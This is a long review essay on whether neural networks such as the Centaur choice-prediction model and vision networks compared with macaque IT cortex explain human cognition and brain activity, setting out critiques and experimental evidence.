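Binz and colleagues conclude that one model can capture human behaviour across many domains, and that the next step is to turn it into a unified theory of cognition. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, note that an earlier version of the paper went further and presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition. They praise the dataset but think even the milder claim is mistaken. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, also think the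 milder claim is mistaken.

### Predicting a player and playing the game

Suppose someone takes 100 turns on two slot machines. The left one pays out 80% of the time and the right one 20%, until the odds swap after the 50th turn. She plays the left machine for 55 turns, notices that it is paying out less often, and plays the right one from then on. A model that always predicts "the same as last time" will be wrong only once in 99 predictions. But if the model plays by itself, it will stay on whichever machine it chooses first.

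Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, use a similar example to explain why a model can predict behaviour well without being able to produce it. They then ran an open-loop simulation, in which Centaur played by itself and was fed its own choices instead of a person's. When the machines swapped, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Llama switched more convincingly, even though it was worse at predicting choices. The comparison was with a simple learning program rather than with people, but people normally switch within several turns.

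Centaur also struggled with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. Players have to discover whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur stuck to old rules and abandoned correct ones far more often than people do.

Binz and colleagues had also run open-loop simulations, which they regard as a much stronger test than prediction. One simulation used the horizon task, in which people choose freely between two slot machines either once or six times. People explore more when they have more choices left, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people 52.8, and Centaur seemed to explore about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues simulated the same task and found that Centaur did not reproduce the effect of having more choices left.

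The two teams measured different things, which may explain part of the conflict. Binz and colleagues compared overall scores and an estimate of how much players favoured the less familiar machine, while Namazova and colleagues tracked how often Centaur chose the better machine on each turn. A player can get a human-like score while choosing in ways people don't. The turn-by-turn pattern is also closer to what psychologists designed the task to reveal.

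*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is more optimistic, and says models like Centaur generate data that is often hard to distinguish from human behaviour. But it also recommends continually checking any such simulator against new human data, which would be wise for anyone who wants to try out an experiment on Centaur before recruiting people.

### Does Centaur need to know the task?

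A model that relies heavily on a person's previous choices could predict her well without any information about the task she is doing. Xie and Zhu found in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices. Centaur could beat the psychologists' models even when the text did not describe a task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models once the researchers removed the earlier choices.

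In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one version they deleted the instructions but kept the record of each turn. In another they kept only the choices, leaving a string of letters. In the third they replaced the instructions with an order to always output J.

Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it was given only letters. Every change made its predictions significantly worse, so it had been using some of the missing information. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

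The result with bare letters is strong evidence that Centaur can do well without information about the task. It is also evidence against the older models, which predicted the choices less accurately even though they were given the rewards. The order to output J is a weaker test than it seems, because the text after it describes a person who often presses other keys. Her choices soon show that she is ignoring the order. Centaur was supposed to predict those choices, so following the order would have been a mistake. A fairer test would have Centaur generate its own choices under the new instruction, with no human choices in the text.

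Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science (*Can AI really simulate human thinking?*) that the wider research programme "is not refuted", because the study covered only four tasks and Centaur still did best with the original text. But he thinks the study has shifted the burden of proof. Binz and colleagues had not answered Live Science's questions by the time it published the article.

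### Taking part or reading about it

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026), in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality*, deny that Centaur is general. They argue that a general model has to do well on tasks that differ in structure, and they imagine a demon that can describe any task completely, including the procedure the player uses. To the demon, all 12,720 pairs of Centaur's 160 experiments are identical, because Centaur's task is always to read a series of tokens and produce the next one. In the demon's view, Centaur reads an account of somebody taking part in an experiment and guesses how it continues, without ever taking part itself.

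The first part of this argument is too broad, because it would also apply to the brain. Described generally enough, a brain does the same thing in every experiment, since it turns signals from the senses into signals to the muscles. Whether Centaur uses one procedure or many depends on what happens between its input and its output. Claude also only produces tokens, yet it uses quite different features to add numbers and to plan rhymes.

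The point about reading a story is harder to answer. A tennis reporter may be good at predicting a player's next shot without being able to play it. If Centaur similarly predicts what a participant will do without being able to do the task itself, it makes sense that an order to output J had so little effect, because the order was addressed to the participant.

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr and colleagues suggest giving people the same texts that Centaur reads. In one experiment, people had to press a key quickly when they saw one colour and do nothing when they saw another. Centaur reads this as lines of text saying that you see the second colour and press X in 381 milliseconds. Someone who reads thousands of these lines and fills in the next one never has to stop herself from pressing a key. If people behaved differently in the two versions, a model that matched their behaviour in the original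 experiment would not necessarily be doing what they did.

### Can a theory come out of a black box?

A theory of the mind specifies people's mental processes, and so it rules some behaviour out. Orr and colleagues point out that no serious theory allows people to remember an event better and better over time, or to learn to repeat actions that bring no reward. Centaur could have learned either pattern if its training data had contained it. And if Centaur's predictions had failed, that would not have counted against any idea about the mind, because researchers could have blamed the data, the training, the design of the network or any of its 70 billion weights. Orr and colleagues therefore call Centaur "not even wrong", a phrase they borrow from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli.

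This is a fair description of the method, but a trained network does make predictions that can fail, as the card-sorting test showed. Binz and colleagues had already published an example of how such predictions can lead to a theory. In the experiment they used, four experts each recommended one of two products, and people chose between the products knowing that some experts were more reliable. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was given the records and produced the rule that people pick the product with more recommendations and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert.

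This rule fitted people's choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but Centaur predicted the choices better still. Binz and colleagues therefore looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In these cases, people chose the product with fewer recommendations because a more reliable expert had recommended it.

So the researchers replaced the rule with a mixture of two habits, counting recommendations and trusting the best experts. Suppose the two least reliable experts recommend product A, and only the most reliable one recommends B. Counting gives A 2 points and B 1. Trusting the best experts, with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 from most to least reliable, gives A 0.375 and B 1. An even mixture gives A about 1.19 and B 1. These scores are close, so the mixture predicts that people will choose B fairly often. On a measure where lower means a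 better fit, the mixture scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur's 72.5 and far better than the first rule's 181.7.

The mixture meets the demand for a theory much better than Centaur does, because it specifies what people pay attention to and new experiments could refute it. Centaur contributed none of the mixture's content, but the researchers used it to learn how much predictable behaviour their first rule had missed and where to look for it. This seems a good use for a black box, and it does not require the box to work like a mind.

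### Grading Centaur's mechanism

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) try to quantify how closely Centaur's workings resemble a person's. They use the two-step task, in which a player first chooses one of two spaceships. Each spaceship usually flies to its own planet, but 30% of the time it flies to the other planet. On arrival, the player chooses one of two aliens, who may give her treasure.

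Suppose a player takes the red spaceship, lands on the planet it seldom visits, and finds treasure. If she repeats whatever paid off, she will take the red spaceship again. If she thinks about the routes, she will take the blue one, which usually goes to that planet. Some people mostly use one strategy, and many mix the two. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play by itself, it produced the same range of strategies. Da Pelo and colleagues accept this result and give Centaur 0.96 out of 1 for matching human performance.

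Their objection is to the way it gets there. From theories of human learning, they derive four requirements:

- The player adjusts her estimate of each option after every reward.
- She works out the value of a spaceship from where it usually goes.
- She remembers her first choice until she sees the result.
- She can hold only three or four items in mind.

They credit Centaur with only the third, so it scores 0.17 for structure. Combined with its scores for performance and generality, that gives it 0.42 overall.

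Da Pelo and colleagues are clearly right about the last requirement, since Centaur can look back over the whole session. Their first two verdicts are less secure. They fail Centaur on the first requirement because its weights do not change while it plays, but language models can learn from a text without changing their weights, so Centaur could keep an updated estimate in its activity. They fail it on the second because its design includes no explicit map of the routes. But researchers have found a map of an ideal observer's beliefs inside small transformers that track hidden states, although nobody designed those networks to contain one.

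Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to show that it is easy to match human choices closely. They gave five general-purpose models information about the game's rewards, without training them on human choices. The best had a loss of about 0.54, compared with Centaur's 0.51. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers estimated the models' probabilities by asking each question 150 times. When they withheld the rewards from the current turn, the loss of the two models they tested rose to 0.67 and 0.69, about the same as for a coin toss. The experiment suggests that much of Centaur's success on this task does not require training on human behaviour. It does not show that the other models reached their answers differently from humans, since their workings are as hidden as Centaur's.

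### Two clocks with the same face

Much of this dispute turns on a simple piece of logic. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that researchers who compare networks with people's behaviour or brain recordings often invite an argument like this:

1. If a network does what the mind does, its output will match the human data.
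2. The network's output matches the human data.
3. So the network does what the mind does.

Concluding that a network models the mind because it predicts human behaviour is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If it has rained, the street is wet, but a wet street does not prove that it has rained, because someone may have washed it. Guest and Martin give the example of two clocks that look the same from outside and show the right time, though one is clockwork and the other digital. Someone who opened the clockwork one and concluded that the other also needed winding would be wrong.

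They also complain that researchers apply the inference in only one direction. Engineers can imperceptibly alter a photograph of a panda so that a network classifies it as a gibbon. Researchers rarely conclude from this that the network is the wrong model of human vision, and usually say that it needs different training or an extra component. No experiment can show that a model is wrong if researchers count matches as evidence for it but never count mismatches as evidence against it.

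But scientists infer causes from effects all the time. A doctor who sees a typical measles rash concludes that the child has measles, although other things can cause a rash. This is inference to the best explanation, and it has the same logical form as the fallacy. Guest and Martin accept this but reply that such inference works only when there are good explanations to choose from, and they suspect that the study of brains and networks does not have them yet.

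Their reply is too general, because some matches are much better evidence than others. A match is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism when a different mechanism would be less likely to produce it. Suppose a network that works like a mind would match people on some test 90% of the time. If a network that works differently would also match them 90% of the time, because its training rewarded it for doing so, the match is no evidence either way. If the second network would match them only 15% of the time, the match raises the odds of a shared mechanism sixfold.

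Most of Centaur's success is close to the first case, since it trained on millions of choices by other people in the same experiments. Its success with the new story is slightly stronger evidence, although the underlying game was the same. The best evidence would come from a test in which the candidate mechanisms would produce different results. To find out whether both clocks are clockwork, for example, you could stop winding them and see whether both stop.

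Researchers who built networks to study the mind used to be more cautious about treating accurate prediction as evidence that a model explains the mind. In *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, Guest and Martin (2025) cite the psychologist James McClelland, who warned in 2009 that matching the data well does not prove a model's explanation correct. They contrast him with more recent researchers who think understanding a phenomenon means, first of all, being able to predict it.

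### What counts as the model's answer?

Researchers must decide what to compare before they can say that a network matches people. A person might take four seconds to press a button, whereas a network produces probabilities and patterns of activity. Researchers therefore need a linking hypothesis, which is an assumption about which measurement of the model corresponds to which measurement of the person. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, make it the second of four stages in testing a network as a model of thought.

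Their running example is a kind of intelligence test in which people see a grid of shapes with one missing and have to choose the shape that completes it. The first stage is to adapt the task to the model. Taylor Webb and his colleagues did this by replacing each shape with numbers for its features, such as type, size and colour. A very simple grid might look like this:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
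| 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | ? |

The numbers rise by two along each row, so the answer is 8. The new version keeps the relations between the items, but it removes part of the task. A person looking at the shapes has to notice that size matters before she can see that it increases.

Whether a model looks human can depend on the linking hypothesis, the rule for comparing its outputs with people's behaviour. The most direct rule is to give the model the same choices as people and count its answers. Another uses the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose that this is 0.9 on an easy grid and 0.6 on a hard one. If researchers count only the most probable answer, the model gets both right, and the grids appear equally difficult for it. If they use the probabilities, the second grid appears harder for the model, as it is for people.

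A third possibility is to compare the length of a model's chain of thought with the time people take. That assumes the written steps reflect the work behind the answer, which they sometimes don't. Binz and colleagues instead predicted how long people took over their choices by using Centaur's uncertainty as a stand-in for theirs, since people respond more slowly when they are more uncertain, according to Hick's law. A statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 77% for the psychologists' models. Da Pelo and colleagues object that this adds little, because Centaur's uncertainty comes from the same choice probabilities that its training had already fitted to people.

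In the third stage, researchers compare the results with human data, including mistakes and the effect of making the grids more complex. Shah and colleagues warn that a model can predict well on average but fail in the condition the experiment was designed to test. When the slot machines swap, for example, nearly every turn is easy to predict except the one where the player changes her mind.

The last stage is to compare different models, or versions of one model with something changed or removed. Webb's team showed that a language model could solve the grids, and later researchers varied the models, format and prompts to find out what that ability depended on. Without such comparisons, a match provides at most a how-possibly explanation.

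Centaur does well at the third stage if the measure is average fit. At the fourth, it is compared mainly with Llama, which differs in not having been trained on the human choices, so the comparison shows that training on records of people's choices helps a network predict people's choices. A more informative test would remove one thing that is essential to a theory, such as information about the routes in the spaceship game, and check whether the predictions fail where the theory implies they should.

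### Better at text, worse at readers

Reading provides a case where prediction and explanation can come apart, because a language model can improve at its own task without becoming more like a person. The usual linking hypothesis is that people spend longer on words they do not expect. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of about 1/1,000 has a surprisal of 10 bits. According to Shah and colleagues, surprisal has predicted how people process sentences as they read and which sentences they find grammatical. Larger models tend to predict text better, but they do not necessarily predict reading times better and can even predict them worse.

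One likely reason is that large models retain facts that most readers don't know. For example, the fact that "The first Secretary-General of the United Nations was Trygve Lie" may appear thousands of times in a large model's training data, so the model might give "Trygve" a probability of 1/2, or 1 bit of surprisal. Most readers have never heard of him, so for them the surprisal might be 10 bits. Suppose each bit slows reading by 3 milliseconds. The large model then predicts a delay of 3 milliseconds, when the real delay is 30. A smaller model that had not retained the name might give it a probability of 1/500, or about 9 bits. It would be much worse at predicting the text, but its predicted delay of 27 milliseconds would be much closer to the real one.

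Memory could have a similar effect. A transformer can use every word that still fits in its input. When a minor character returns after 20 pages, it may assign a fairly high probability to her name, while a human reader may have forgotten her and have to stop and think.

In both cases the model predicts better because it lacks a human limit, but a theory of reading has to explain the effects of that limit. People may make the best predictions they can with what they have read and can remember. If so, a model trained on far more text that forgets nothing would be closer to an ideal reader but a worse description of a real one. Shah and colleagues note that surprisal estimates from a model's intermediate layers sometimes match human behaviour better than those from its final layer. Perhaps the later layers refine the predictions in ways that readers don't, though there could be other reasons.

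Researchers can test these explanations by making models worse on purpose. They could train one network on about as much text as a person reads, and make another gradually lose track of distant words. If only the second network predicted the pauses at returning characters, that would be evidence that forgetting causes the pauses. Training a network directly on reading times, as Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on choices, might well predict the pauses better than either, but it would not show whether readers pause because they have forgotten the character.

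## Do neural networks work like the brain?

Centaur's success at predicting choices is weak evidence about how people make them. Brain recordings allow a more direct comparison because they capture some of what happens between seeing a problem and answering it. A how-actually explanation also requires a network's internal states to correspond to those of the brain. Most of the evidence comes from studies of vision, where researchers can record from small groups of cells in macaque monkeys.

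### How to score a network against a brain

Researchers show a monkey and a network the same pictures, often more than a thousand. Electrodes measure how strongly the cells at each recording site respond, and a program stores the activation of the units in one layer of the network. The researchers then look for weights that turn those activations into the response at each site:

predicted response = w₁ × unit 1 + w₂ × unit 2 + w₃ × unit 3 + …

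Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, fit the weights on four fifths of the pictures and test them on the rest, so weights that suit only the first set will score poorly. The score is the share of the variance in the recorded responses that the formula predicts, calculated as the square of the correlation between predicted and recorded responses.

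Cells respond a little differently each time the same picture appears, so the researchers correct for this noise. Suppose the correlation is 0.6, the site's reliability is 0.81, and the network always gives the same output. Dividing 0.6 by the square root of 0.81 gives 0.67, and squaring that gives a score of 44%, compared with 36% without the correction.

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues showed that a network trained to classify pictures, without any brain data, could predict responses in the macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex, an area important for recognising objects. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a review of such comparisons, reports that the network accounted for a little over half the variance in those responses. The review also describes how Pouya Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design patterns that would excite cells in V4, an earlier visual area.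 The cells fired 39% faster than they had for any natural image. This is better evidence than a good fit to ordinary photographs, because the researchers had to predict responses to pictures unlike any the animals had seen.

Researchers have also compared a language model's activity with the brain activity of people reading the same sentences. In an experiment cited in slides from the Swiss university EPFL (2025), Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to choose sentences that would raise or lower activity in people's language areas.

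However, networks with different designs can all score highly. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine designs with human brain scans in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*. All nine predicted the scan data well once the researchers had trained them and fitted them to the brain data.

### Can the brain predict the network?

Suppose a brain area responds only to an object's shape and size, while a network responds to shape, size and the fine texture of the background. The network's responses can predict the brain area's perfectly, but the brain area's responses could not predict those of the network's texture units. The usual score tests only how well the network predicts the brain, so it would not show this difference.

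*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) therefore reversed the test, using responses in macaque IT cortex to predict the responses of network units. Networks that predicted about half the variance in IT often contained many units that IT could not predict. Between two monkeys, prediction worked about equally well in both directions.

The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), it used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, and another 300 that showed the objects in unusual forms, such as outlines and drawings. An earlier conference version, Muzellec and Kar's *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), used recordings from 288 sites in two macaques and answers from 80 people asked to tell the objects apart. The 10% of model units that IT activity predicted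 best were better at predicting which pictures people and monkeys would find difficult than the 10% it predicted worst.

Electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the cells in IT, so a unit that seems to have no counterpart in the brain might match cells that nobody recorded. The comparison between monkeys only partly addresses this problem, because the predictions in both directions can be equally good without being very good, and the electrodes miss most cells in both animals. The link to behaviour addresses it better, because if the electrodes had missed the matching cells by chance, we wouldn't expect the unmatched units to also be worse at predicting behaviour.

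Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, also raise the sampling problem, but they argue for predicting in both directions, from network to brain and from brain to network. They hold that a network should pass the same test as another animal, so researchers should relate it to a brain the way they relate two brains. When they compared networks with human brain scans, only the brain-to-network predictions clearly separated the candidates. The best match was a network whose training encouraged neighbouring units to respond alike, as neighbouring cells in the visual cortex tend to do.

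The asymmetry is not inevitable. Kostousov and colleagues trained one type of network to concentrate its activity in fewer patterns, and the variance that IT could predict rose from 12% to 29%. They combine the two directions in a single score:

combined score = 2 × forward × reverse ÷ (forward + reverse)

The combined score rose from about 20% to 31%. Since the reverse score was 29%, this implies a forward score of about 33%, so the network became more symmetric partly by getting worse at predicting the brain. Activity with fewer patterns may also be easier to predict from any source, even if it is no more like a brain's.

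### Where an object is and where it seems to be

After you watch stripes drift to the right for a while, a stationary object looks slightly further left than it is. The image on your retina is the same as before, so the illusion separates the object's real position from its apparent one. In *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks*, Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026) used this illusion to find out which position the inferior temporal (IT) cortex represents.

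They asked 79 people to click on the centre of objects they had seen for a tenth of a second. Those who had watched stripes moving right clicked 0.20 degrees further left on average than people who had seen no stripes, and those who had watched stripes moving left clicked 0.13 degrees further right. (A little finger at arm's length covers about one degree.)

In two macaques, the researchers fitted a formula that estimates an object's position from IT activity, then applied the same formula after the monkeys watched moving stripes. After stripes moving right, the estimated position shifted 0.71 degrees left. After stripes moving left, it shifted 0.14 degrees right, which could easily have been chance. The monkeys did not report where they saw the objects, so the evidence that IT represents apparent position depends on a clear shift in one direction and its resemblance to what people reported.

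Several networks contained at least as much information about position as the IT recordings, but none showed the illusion. The table shows the difference between the average positions after leftward and rightward stripes.

| | Difference in position |
|---|---|
| People | 0.33° |
| Macaque IT | 0.84° |
| SlowFast, a network trained on videos | 0.02° |
| The other six networks tested | Less than 0.01° |

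Five of these networks process each picture separately, so they could not have shown the illusion without changes. Yakubovskaya and colleagues made the networks' units respond less over time, as IT cells do, but the illusion still didn't appear. The failures of SlowFast and a network with feedback connections are more informative, because both can take earlier images into account. When the researchers altered three networks' activity as the stripes had altered IT activity, the illusion appeared. Those networks can therefore represent the shift but lack a process that produces it.

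Here the networks are more accurate than people, which makes them worse models of human vision. Similarly, a language model that retains every name it has processed is a worse model of a human reader, who would forget some of them.

### Learning the same eight objects

A study from July 2026 is more encouraging for people who use networks as models of the brain. In *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026) trained three macaques to recognise eight objects in varied positions and against varied backgrounds. They then compared activity in these monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex with the same activity in three monkeys that had not learned the task.

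The researchers also took 11 networks that could already classify ordinary photographs and trained 660 versions of them on the monkeys' 800 training pictures. On new pictures, 208 versions were about as accurate as the trained monkeys. The table compares the changes in their IT-like layers with the differences between the two groups of monkeys.

| Measure | Increase in trained monkeys | Networks with a similar change |
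|---|---|---|
| How selectively a site responds to particular objects | 63% | 80% |
| How far activity groups pictures by object | 41% | 61% |
| How accurately a simple formula can identify the object from activity | 23% | 36% |

Only 59 of the 208 networks matched the monkeys on all three measures, but those 59 were also best at reproducing effects that the researchers had not used to select them. For example, although the task rewarded only recognising the object, IT in the trained monkeys contained more information about the object's size and position, but not significantly more about its rotation. The 59 networks reproduced this pattern better than the others.

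The changes in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex were modest, and most of the learning seems to have happened elsewhere in the brain. James DiCarlo gives a reason to expect this in York University's *Learning to identify new objects reshapes parts of the brain, research finds*: "You wouldn't want your whole visual system to become an elephant detector."

The researchers didn't record the same monkeys before and after training, so the differences could partly reflect differences between individual animals. Their statistical checks make this unlikely to be the whole explanation, but six monkeys is a small sample. The results also don't show that monkeys learn by the same procedure as the networks, which used backpropagation, a method most neuroscientists consider unrealistic for a brain. One training method imitated the feedback the monkeys received for choosing between two objects. The changes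 it produced in the network matched those in IT about as often as the other methods' changes did, but its pattern of easy and difficult pictures was less like the monkeys'. The networks are therefore better supported as models of what changes in IT than of how the brain makes those changes.

### Judging a research programme

It is hard to say whether such mixed results favour networks as models of the brain. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, argue that critics should not expect any current network to be the correct model. They draw on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that members of a research programme keep its core assumptions while testing and replacing the hypotheses around them.

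When the planet Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and looked for an unknown planet, which turned out to be Neptune. They later looked for another planet to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit but found none, and Einstein's theory eventually explained the irregularities. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its changes lead to new predictions that turn out to be right, and degenerating if they only repair old failures.

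Doerig and colleagues describe a research programme they call neuroconnectionism. Its core claim is that networks of simple units are a good language for stating theories of how the brain computes. Around this core is a belt of assumptions that researchers can revise, including choices about a network's design, training data, goal and learning rule. If a network misclassifies a slightly altered photograph that people recognise easily, Doerig and colleagues would conclude that the network lacks something the brain has, and try to find out what.

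Some of the networks' failures have helped researchers learn about the brain. *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution* (Kar, Kubilius and colleagues, 2019) reported that networks without feedback connections explained less than 20% of the variance in inferior temporal (IT) cortex activity between 150 and 200 milliseconds after a picture appeared, which was when IT activity came to identify the object in many of the harder pictures. The researchers inferred that the brain needs feedback connections to recognise such objects.

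This defence partly answers Guest and Martin's complaint that researchers count matches in favour of networks but never count mismatches against them. On Lakatos's view, mismatches count against a programme if researchers' responses to them stop producing successful predictions. The study of the eight objects supports the programme because the networks predicted changes that the researchers had not selected them to match.

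Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), however, report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that on three benchmarks the resemblance between networks and primate vision has levelled off, and in some cases declined, as networks have reached or passed human accuracy. This undermines the hope that progress in AI will automatically produce better models of the brain. It doesn't refute neuroconnectionism, since researchers can build networks specifically to model the brain instead of borrowing them from engineers. But neuroconnectionism could be a useful language for stating theories even if every theory stated in it so far is wrong, so defending the programme doesn't show that any existing network explains how people see.

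### Predicting the right activity from the wrong features

Jeffrey Bowers, one of Centaur's critics, and other colleagues raised a related objection to models of vision in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022). They argue that a network can predict brain activity well by using features that people do not use, because those features can occur together with the ones people do use in ordinary pictures, which makes them hard to tell apart.

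Suppose a brain cell responds to the shape of a cat, while a network unit responds to fur. In a set of photographs of cats and cars, the unit's activity would predict the cell's activity perfectly. A researcher could tell them apart by showing a cat's outline filled with the texture of elephant skin. The cell would still respond, but the unit would not. In an experiment with pictures like this, people usually named the shape, while standard image classifiers often named the texture. Bowers and colleagues therefore want researchers to rely less on scores for large sets of pictures and more on experiments that change one feature at a time.

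*Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) shows how misleading such scores can be. Some researchers had suggested that language shapes human vision, partly because models trained only on text can predict how the visual cortex responds to pictures. The study compared these predictions for four people and six macaques, using 1,000 pictures with captions. The patterns were very similar in both species, although macaques have no language. A picture of a dog on a beach and its caption contain much of the same information, which may be enough for a good prediction even if the model and the cortex process that information quite differently.

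A network's overall accuracy in predicting brain responses can also hide which parts of those responses it misses. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) separates the visual responses of eight people into patterns and checks which ones a network recovers, using predictions from other people's brains to gauge what is possible. It finds mismatches that a single score would hide.

The objection is strongest against scores from ordinary photographs. It is weaker against Bashivan's artificial patterns or the study of the eight objects, because a network that relied on the wrong features would be less likely to succeed on unusual pictures or to predict the side effects of learning. The networks failed the motion illusion test, which is the kind of controlled experiment that Bowers and colleagues recommend.

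### From seeing to reasoning

Besides recognising an elephant, the trained monkeys had to remember the picture, compare it with two options and touch the right one. Sörensen and colleagues note that no comparable network models exist for the brain areas that carry out these later steps. Even in IT, how well networks match the brain seems to depend on what the animal is doing. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compares 38 networks with two monkeys and reports a poorer match when the monkeys were actively identifying objects than when they were just looking.

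Language models are closer to reasoning than image classifiers are, but a match with the brain's language areas would not show that they reason as people do. Some people who have lost most of their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and play chess, so some human reasoning doesn't depend on those areas. A language model could therefore process sentences much as people do but solve problems differently.

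The results from vision bear on Fazi's view that people and machines share no abstractions. If a simple formula can use a network's activity to predict half the variance in a monkey's visual cortex, then networks and primate brains evidently have some features that can be translated from one to the other. The network units that IT activity cannot predict are a reasonable place to look for unfamiliar concepts, although some may only track unimportant visual details.

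Whether a network matches the visual cortex is not enough to show whether it has its own standards of reasoning. Two doctors' brains might respond almost identically to an X-ray even though only one doctor draws a conclusion the evidence supports. And a mathematician who has been blind from birth follows the same rules of proof as sighted mathematicians.

A better comparison would look at the intermediate steps that people and networks take to solve the same problem. Llama, for example, finds the month six months after August by first adding 8 and 6 to get 14. If researchers could detect activity representing 14 in people solving this problem, that would be evidence of a shared step. If they instead found activity representing September, October and the following months in turn, that would suggest people count through the calendar, which Llama does not seem to do.
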